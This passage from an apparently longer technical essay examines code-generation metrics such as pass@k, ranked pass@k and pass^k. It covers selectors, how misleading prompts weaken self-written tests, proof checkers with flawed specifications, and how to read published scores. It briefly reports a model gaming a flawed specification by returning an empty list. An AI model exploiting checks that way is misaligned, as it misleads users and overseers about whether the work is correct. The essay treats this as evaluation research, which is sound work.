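| MBPP, Qwen-14B | 71.8 → 55.5 | 77.2 → 68.0 | 83.9 → 80.7 | 44 → 50 |
| MBPP, Qwen-32B | 70.6 → 58.5 | 74.7 → 68.7 | 78.7 → 78.7 | 50 → 50 |
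| LiveCodeBench, Qwen-7B | 52.1 → 47.0 | 75.7 → 71.3 | 88.5 → 86.0 | 65 → 62 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen-14B | 66.3 → 57.1 | 80.5 → 72.7 | 90.6 → 86.0 | 59 → 54 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen-32B | 74.5 → 66.6 | 86.4 → 80.3 | 91.2 → 88.4 | 71 → 63 |

Even with the original prompts, the results vary widely. On HumanEval+, Qwen-14B scored 84.78% with one sample, 85.23% with selection and 93.29% with an oracle. Generating 64 programs and testing them therefore closed only 5% of the gap between one sample and the oracle, a gain of less than one task. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen-7B rose from 52.14% to 75.68% with selection, closing 65% of the gap to the oracle score of 88.51%. One possible reason for the difference is that wrong programs for HumanEval+ often fail only on unusual inputs, which the model's own tests also miss. The benchmark can't fully explain the difference, because CodeT closed only about 20%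 of the gap on LiveCodeBench with an older model.

The false statement lowered Selected@64 in all eleven cases, by 8.4 points on average, and raised Trap@64 in all eleven, by 4.3 points on average. About half of the loss in Selected@64 would therefore have occurred even if an oracle had chosen the programs, because fewer pools contained a correct one. The increase in Trap@64 was statistically significant in only four cases, but chance is unlikely to explain an increase in all eleven.

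He and colleagues describe this as a failure of selection, but the selector recovered about the same share of the gap between the average candidate and the oracle, averaging 41% with the original prompts and 40% with the false statement. Selection even made up some of the 10.8-point drop in the score for one sample. Trap@64 rose mainly because the false statement widened the gap, lowering the average quality of the candidates more than it lowered the oracle's score.

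### Tests that repeat the program's mistakes

There is still good evidence that the false statement damaged the tests. On HumanEval+, 40.6% of the lists in Qwen-32B's tests were unsorted with the original prompt, 41.8% with the irrelevant sentence added, and 21.8% when the prompt falsely said that the input was sorted. A program that works only on sorted lists can pass if the tests contain few unsorted ones.

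A further experiment kept the programs that Qwen-7B had written from the false prompts but used tests written from the original prompts. Trap@64 fell by 2.9 points with tests by Qwen-7B, 7.9 with tests by Qwen-32B and 4.3 with tests by GPT-4o-mini. In contrast, using 30 tests written from the false prompt instead of 5 made no difference on HumanEval+ and lowered Trap@64 by 2.6 points on MBPP.

Models can also make this mistake without being given false information. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write tests for programs known to be faulty. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when they were written after the faulty program in the same conversation, compared with 25% when they were written from the task description alone. Both figures are low partly because the researchers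 chose faults that were hard to find.

The models that saw the code wrote no fewer tests and ran no less of the program, but their tests often ran the faulty part and expected the wrong output, probably because the models treated the program's behaviour as correct. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code in LLM-Generated Unit Tests* (2026) reports a similar problem. Only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one.

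These results support writing tests from the task description in a separate conversation, as CodeT does. But such tests can still be wrong if the description is wrong or the model misunderstands it. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, tests written this way missed three quarters of the faults.

Asking several judges has the same weakness if they make the same mistakes. In a mathematics experiment by Iyengar, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements was no real improvement over using one. On science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, taking the majority raised the final score by up to 4.8 points.

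### What independent evidence recovered

He and colleagues also tried to repair the selection with a different kind of evidence. They gave GPT-4o-mini the task without the false statement and had it judge whether each candidate relied on unjustified assumptions. They used this auditor only on tasks that a statistical model had flagged as risky. On HumanEval+ with Qwen-7B, it raised Selected@64 from 77.0% to 81.8%, and auditing from several perspectives raised it to 82.4%. The full rise from 77.0% to 82.4% is about eight of 148 tasks. They report that this recovers 42% of the remaining gap, measured from the original selector's score, not from random choice.

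Some of the gain came from better information about the task. Before the audit, the system added new programs to the pool, written from a description with the false statement removed. A simple rule that preferred those programs when their test scores were close to the best gained 4.1 points without an auditor. A deployed system wouldn't normally have a corrected description. The auditor still gained 3.4 points when its input included the false statement, but the new programs were still in the pool.

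The gains were also smaller on LiveCodeBench, where the best version of the auditor gained nothing with Qwen-7B, one task with Qwen-14B and two with Qwen-32B. The experiment shows that a different source of evidence can help when more tests of the same kind don't, but it probably overstates how much a real system would gain.

### How far better tests raise the ceiling

Better tests can remove many false positives. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), adding generated tests to 257 problems lowered the average share of wrong programs that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%.

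That change would raise the ceiling from 75% to 92% for a task with p = 20%, and from 11% to 32% for a task with p = 1%. At p = 1%, most of the programs that passed would still be wrong. Better tests therefore help on hard tasks, but resampling those tasks remains risky unless the tests are almost perfect.

Even the tests used for scoring can be too weak. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. An oracle score based on the old tests would have counted the rejected patches as correct.

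Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. *CodeContests-O* (2026) compares several sets of tests for programming-contest problems. Its own tests rejected 90.89% of wrong programs, while the original set rejected 81.52%. The HardTests set rejected 89.17% of wrong programs but accepted only 68.06% of correct programs.

The problem is worse in large software projects. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 issues and ran those tests on more than 80,000 patches. GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 88.57% of wrong patches but accepted only 50.20% of correct ones. At those rates, on a task where p is 20%, about half of the accepted patches would be correct. Only 9.21% of the issues got tests from GPT-5.6-sol that reproduced the original bug, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one. No other agent did better on this combined measure.

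One of its tests concerned a setting in the web server Caddy that holds several network addresses. The test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and required an error when the setting was empty, though the official tests don't require one. As a result, it accepted a wrong patch and rejected a correct one. Neither point was in the issue, so some of these disagreements come from unclear tasks as well as poor tests.

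Looking for inputs on which the candidates disagree may be more effective. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read two programs, run them and search for an input that gives different outputs. The system then runs all the candidates on such inputs and chooses by agreement. This improved selection by up to 10 to 15 points over earlier methods that run the code. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, the method did better than voting on the benchmark's own test inputs. But better inputs don't help a majority vote when most candidates share the same mistake.

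### Proof checkers and wrong specifications

A proof checker seems to avoid the ceiling. The model writes a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification, which states precisely what the program must do. A sound checker never accepts an invalid proof, so f is zero for programs that violate the specification. Stroebl and colleagues therefore count proof checkers as oracles.

But the specification may not match what the user meant. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. An unsound specification can accept a program that is wrong for the user, which produces a false positive even though every proof is valid. An incomplete specification can reject a correct program.

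*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) describes a flawed specification for a program that had to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification said that a number is in the result exactly when it is in the input and appears once in the result. It should have required every number in the input to appear in the result. A model found that returning an empty list satisfies the specification, because no number then appears once in the result. Sampling until the checker accepts a program would make such a shortcut more likely to turn up.

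Experienced developers can make subtler mistakes of this kind. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. In the code for FrodoKEM, an encryption method, one routine always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version. All the proofs succeeded, and the smallest version passed its tests. Tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the error.

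Specifications can also be tested, and *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) does this by running them on outputs known to be right or wrong. In one example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list accepted any result that wasn't negative, so a program that returned 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 had a valid proof. Checking the specification against a wrong answer caught the fault. Like other tests, this check can't catch a missing requirement that none of its examples covers.

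## Which score to report for which use

A score predicts what a user will get only if the evaluation and the product choose programs in the same way. The main uses, with the score that fits each, are:

| Use | Score to report |
|---|---|
| One suggestion in an editor | pass@1, at the product's own settings |
| A panel of alternatives | ranked pass@k, where k is the number of programs the user will read |
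| An agent that can run a project's tests | ranked pass@1 on hidden scoring tests, with as many attempts as the product makes |
| A task with a sound proof checker | pass@k, where k is the number of attempts the budget allows |
| Unattended generation that must succeed every time | the chance that all k attempts succeed |

### One suggestion in an editor

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant launched in 2021, shows its suggestions as grey text at the user's cursor. In *Exploring the Design Space of AI Based Code Completion Engines*, Thakkar (2023) reverse-engineered an early version of its extension for the VS Code editor. By default, the extension requested one suggestion from the model at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. If the user wanted alternatives, it requested two or three at temperature 0.2. A separate panel requested ten.

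Pass@1 with greedy decoding matches the default. It is still only a rough guide, because benchmarks such as HumanEval ask for a whole function from a self-contained description, while Copilot usually completed a single line in an existing project. In Thakkar's tests, adding snippets from the project's other files to the prompt raised the share of first lines that exactly matched the real code by 11 to 26 percentage points. Replacing a 12-billion-parameter Codex model with a 175-billion-parameter one raised it by only 2 to 3 points. Pass@1 measured without project files therefore leaves out the larger effect.

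The extension also skipped requests that were unlikely to produce a useful suggestion. A very small model estimated this likelihood from details such as the last character typed, and the extension sent no request if the score was below 0.15. It also discarded very repetitive output, which ranking by mean log-probability tends to favour. An evaluation of such a product needs both the percentage of suggestions that are correct and the percentage of cursor positions that get a correct suggestion. If the extension makes a suggestion at 60 of 100 positions and 30 of the suggestions are correct, these figures are 50% and 30%.

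GitHub uses several measures. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes tests in which a model completes code in real repositories and GitHub checks whether the project still builds and passes its tests. A second language model grades the suggestions for quality, relevance and helpfulness, and developers try new models in their own work. Finally, GitHub compares models in live use by measuring how often users accept suggestions and how many of the accepted characters they keep.

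Copilot's developers originally tuned it for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. A user may also accept a suggestion in order to edit it. The version that Thakkar examined therefore checked the code again at intervals from 15 seconds to 10 minutes after acceptance, and counted the suggestion as still present if the user had changed less than about half of it. These figures measure whether a suggestion saved typing, not whether it was correct, so they complement pass@1 but can't replace it.

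### A panel of alternatives

When a panel shows every candidate the system generated, their order doesn't affect ranked pass@k, but it does affect how many wrong programs the user has to read before reaching a correct one.

In *GitHub Copilot*, Siroš, Singelée and Preneel (2024) tested Copilot's panel of suggestions on 1,760 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding interviews. They submitted every suggestion to the site's hidden tests. One problem asks whether a number stays the same after its digits are reversed twice. Copilot's first two C++ suggestions passed only 38 of the 129 tests, and the third passed them all. If any correct suggestion counts, this problem scores the same as one where the first suggestion was right. Across the study, counting only the first suggestion lowered the success rate by 10% to 30%.

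Copilot sometimes produced no suggestions, even after five requests, and Siroš and colleagues left those problems out of their percentages. The last column puts them back in as failures:

| Language | Problems without suggestions | Any suggestion correct, as published | Any suggestion correct, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 5 | 75.7% | 76.5% |
| C++ | 7 | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Python | 469 | 66.9% | 50.5% |
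| Rust | 246 | 62.2% | 57.5% |

Java and C++ rise slightly because the published figures average over three difficulty levels, while the last column weights every problem equally. Python falls from third place to last. A user who asks for help and gets nothing would surely count that as a failure.

Longer lists also contain more wrong programs. *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer* (2022) compared Copilot with students on five programming exercises, asking Copilot for its top ten suggestions five times. On one exercise, every first-ranked suggestion was correct, but the share of correct suggestions fell to 92% for the top five and 76% for the top ten. Of the students' submissions, 79% were correct. On another exercise, none of the top three suggestions was correct in any of the five attempts.

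The cost of reading can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose it takes ten minutes to write a function by hand and one minute to read a suggestion and recognise whether it is correct. Half of the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 60% per suggestion, and half are hard, with a success rate of 5%. The user can't tell which is which, and reads until a suggestion is correct or until reaching a limit:

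| Limit | Finds a correct program | Average minutes spent reading | Average minutes saved, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 suggestion | 32.5% | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 suggestions | 53.9% | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 suggestions | 70.1% | 4.8 | 2.2 |

Pass@10 is more than twice pass@1, yet a user willing to read all ten programs saves slightly less time than one who reads only the first. If the first three programs are wrong, the task is probably hard, and the fourth has a 9% chance of being correct. Reading it takes a minute and a correct program saves ten, so on average reading it takes more time than it saves. A product with these success rates should show three programs, and its makers should report ranked pass@3 along with the reading time.

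Real users don't read so methodically. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of programmers at work, found that some of them combined pieces of several suggestions or used the panel to look up library functions. A panel can therefore be useful even if no program in it is correct. Some participants treated a pattern that appeared in many suggestions as a sign of confidence, an informal version of choosing by agreement. Some also believed that the top suggestion had to be the closest to what they wanted, so a poor ranking may mislead users as well as add to their reading time.

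### How Copilot ordered its suggestions

There is fairly good evidence that Copilot once ranked suggestions by token probability, though perhaps not by the exact mean log-probability. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) used the August 2021 preview version, which gave each suggestion a score labelled "mean prob." and made the highest-scoring one the default. A Copilot maintainer explained online that the score aggregated the probabilities of all the tokens.

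That does not specify the formula. If Copilot averaged the probabilities, it could order programs differently than if it averaged their logs. A program whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a mean probability of 0.63, so it ranks above a program with 0.6 for every token. By mean log-probability it ranks below that program, at −0.84 against −0.51, because one improbable token lowers the mean log-probability much more than the mean probability. Siroš and colleagues, who used a later version, also describe the panel as running from best to worst but give no rule for the order.

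The question matters less for Copilot today. GitHub's documentation for VS Code now describes two kinds of suggestion, the grey text at the cursor and "next edit suggestions", which predict where the user will want to make a change and what it should be. It doesn't mention the panel. When someone asked on GitHub why the editor's documentation left out the panel, a maintainer called it "an early user model" and said the documentation was directing users to other features. For both current kinds, the natural score is again the success of a single suggestion, and for next edits that score has to include whether the location was right.

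### Agents with tests and tasks with proof checkers

A software agent's whole session counts as one attempt, even if the agent runs the project's tests and revises its patch many times. Jiang and colleagues argue that an engineer runs an agent once on a task and needs it to work, rather than running it fifty times and picking the best result. For an agent used that way, the score to report is pass@1 over whole sessions.

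Some systems start several sessions and submit the patch they rank highest. Their score is ranked pass@1, where n is the number of sessions. The evaluator should let the agent run the tests that a real project would have at the start of the work, but keep the scoring tests hidden. If an agent may also submit nothing, the evaluator should report the percentages of issues with a correct patch, a wrong patch and no patch. Suppose agent X delivers a correct patch on 60% of issues and a wrong one on 40%, while agent Y delivers a correct patch on 55%, a wrong one on 10% and no patch on the other 35%. The usual score counts only correct patches and puts X ahead by 5 points, but Y would be the better choice where a wrong patch does serious harm.

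With a sound proof checker and a specification that matches what the user meant, the system can keep trying until the checker accepts a program. Pass@k is then the share of tasks on which the user receives a correct program, provided that an attempt counts as successful only if the checker accepts its proof. The budget determines k. If an attempt costs $0.50, including checking, and the user will spend up to $10 per task, the score to report is pass@20. On a task with a 10% success rate per attempt, pass@20 is 88%, and the average spending is $4.39 because the system stops at the first success.

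### Code that must work every time

Some systems generate code repeatedly with nobody watching. One might write a fresh script every night to import data in whatever format a supplier has sent. The score for such a system is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this is simply p multiplied by itself k times. Pass^k equals pass@k at k = 1, and then the two scores move apart. Suppose an evaluator runs a system 20 times on one task and it succeeds 18 times. The unbiased estimates are:

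| k | At least one success (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 55.3% |
| 10 | 100% | 23.7% |

The pass^k column is $\binom{18}{k}/\binom{20}{k}$. Raising the observed rate to the power k would give 34.9% at k = 10, but on average this shortcut overestimates pass^k, for the same reason that the corresponding shortcut underestimates pass@k.

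High reliability over many runs requires a success rate close to 100%. To have a 95% chance of 20 successes in a row, a system needs a success rate of 99.74% on each run. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence takes nearly 1,170 independent runs without a failure, which is far more testing than most benchmarks provide.

The score suits systems that write new code each time. If a system writes a program once and a company then runs that program every night, the risk is that this particular program fails on some inputs, and generating more programs reveals little about that. Pass@1 with demanding scoring tests is more informative, as are checks on the program's output while it runs.

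The name "reliability@k" can mislead. Jiang and colleagues use it for their corrected version of pass@k, which is still the chance that at least one of k sessions succeeds. For a system with p = 50%, reliability@5 is 97%, while pass^5, the chance that all five sessions succeed, is 3%.

Working code can also be unsafe, and ordinary unit tests seldom reveal it. Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot 89 programming scenarios in which a careless solution would create a known security weakness, and about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The scenarios were chosen to invite mistakes, so the figure is weak evidence about everyday code. Still, anyone who leaves a system unattended should require programs to pass a security check to count as successful. Jiang and colleagues added such a check to ten tasks with three agents, rejecting programs that contained several risky commands, and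 the scores didn't change. Their scanner looked for only seven patterns, and a program with one of them still passed, so the test was too lenient to show much.

### What pass@k is good for

Pass@k is still useful for several decisions that depend on what a model can produce, such as whether to improve the selector or the model. Only pass@k, which is the oracle's score, shows how many correct programs the selector is missing.

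Pass@k also shows which tasks a model can learn from in reinforcement learning. If the model generates 16 programs for a task and all of them fail, there is no success to reinforce. A task with a pass@1 of only 5% has a pass@16 of 56%, which means that 56% of groups of 16 programs will include at least one correct program.

Yin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, tested a model of 3 billion parameters on a version of APPS. It failed in all 16 samples on 59.62% of the introductory problems and solved fewer than 7.2% of the competition problems. After language models rewrote the descriptions of difficult tasks to make them clearer, the share of tasks with some usable result among 16 samples rose from 58.31% to 70.13%. A result probably counts as usable if it passes some of the tests, since the model fully solved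 only about 40% of even the introductory problems.

Training can use pass@k as its goal, too. The simplest version that Le Bronnec and colleagues describe gives a program credit only if the group would have failed without it. If r_j is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, the credit for program i is

$$A_i=\max_j r_j-\max_{j\neq i} r_j$$

If only one program in a group of four is correct, it gets a credit of 1. If two are correct, neither gets any credit, because removing one would still leave a correct program in the group. A refinement called PKPO averages the credit over every smaller set of k programs that could be drawn from the group. With two correct programs and k = 2, each correct program is the only correct one in two of the six possible pairs, so its credit is 2/6.

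In Le Bronnec and colleagues' experiments, PKPO raised pass@1 by 7.2 points, less than rewarding each correct program separately did. It raised pass@10 by 14.9 points and pass@100 by 15.5, more than the separate rewards did. The better training method depends on how many attempts the finished product will make, and reporting only pass@1 would have left out PKPO's larger gains at 10 and 100 attempts.

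### When a weak selector hides what a model can do

Readers will overrate a product if they mistake pass@k for what a user receives. They can also underrate a model by judging it from the output of a poor selector. Codex wrote a correct program for 24.1% of the APPS test tasks, but CodeRanker delivered a correct one for only 4.5%. Someone who saw only the 4.5% would have concluded that Codex could not solve the other tasks, when a better selector could have delivered correct programs for more of them without any change to the model.

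The choice of score matters most for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's system card for its reasoning model o3-mini, published in January 2025, reports results on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The model had 12 attempts at each challenge. Repeated attempts make sense here because an attacker can tell when one has worked, and so doesn't need a selector to choose among them.

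Suppose a model succeeds half the time on 20 of 100 hacking challenges and 5% of the time on the other 80. Its pass@1 is 14% and its pass@12 is 57%. Pass@1 is the right score for estimating how often a single careless prompt leads to a break-in, and pass@12 is the right one for a persistent attacker who can make 12 attempts. Twelve failures on a challenge don't show that the model can't solve it, because the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still 22% per attempt.

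Pass@k can still overstate the danger. It is calculated as if a failed attempt used only computing time and left the target unchanged, but a real failure may alert a defender or lock an account. Safety evaluators should also report how many attempts an attacker could realistically make, and the resources and risks each one involves.

### Reading a published score

A reader needs to find six things: the number of programs that count (k), the number generated (n), the rule for choosing among them, the tests that this rule could use, the temperature and the cost. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, is a useful exercise because it gives two scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified:

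| | Standard score, 77.2% | "High compute" score, 82.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Patches submitted per issue (k) | 1 | 1 |
| Attempts per submission (n) | 1 | "multiple" |
| Selector | none | a filter that discards patches breaking existing tests, then an internal scoring model |
| Tests available to the selector | none needed | the project's visible tests, not the hidden ones |
| Temperature | not given | not given |
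| Cost per issue | not given | not given |

The 77.2% is pass@1, averaged over ten trials on all 500 issues. The 82.0% is ranked pass@1 rather than pass@k, because the system made several attempts but had to submit one patch without seeing the hidden tests. It is more useful than an oracle score would have been, because a user with the same selector could expect to benefit from the extra attempts. However, the selector used a scoring model internal to Anthropic, so a customer who only ran Sonnet 4.5 several times would not have had the same system.

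The gain of 4.8 points is about 24 more issues solved. Whether that justifies the extra attempts depends on n. If n were eight, the system would make 3,500 more attempts over the 500 issues than with one attempt each, or about 146 for each additional issue solved, not counting the compute used by the scoring model. The announcement also gives no oracle score for the pool, so readers can't tell how much of the gap between the single-attempt and oracle scores the selector closed.

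Smaller details of the set-up can matter as much as the number of attempts. Jiang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 under two system prompts that gave the agent different names. With eight runs on each of ten tasks, pass@5 was 98.8% under one prompt and 79.3% under the other. The difference amounts to only about two tasks, so it may be partly due to chance, but scores reported for the same model could easily differ by this much.

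### What a report should state

- k, n, and whether the score counts any correct program among k random ones, any among the k top-ranked, or only cases in which all k are correct.
- How the selector works, including any other model it uses, and which tests or test inputs it could see.
- The scores of random choice, greedy decoding and the oracle, with random choice and the oracle measured on the selector's own pool.
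- The model version, the prompt, the tools and the temperature, and whether the temperature was the same for every k.
- The number of tasks, how the evaluation counted tasks with no output, and an error range that covers the choice of tasks.
- How often the system delivered a wrong program and how often it delivered nothing.
- The full cost per task, including running tests, scoring candidates and, where people have to choose, the time they spend reading.
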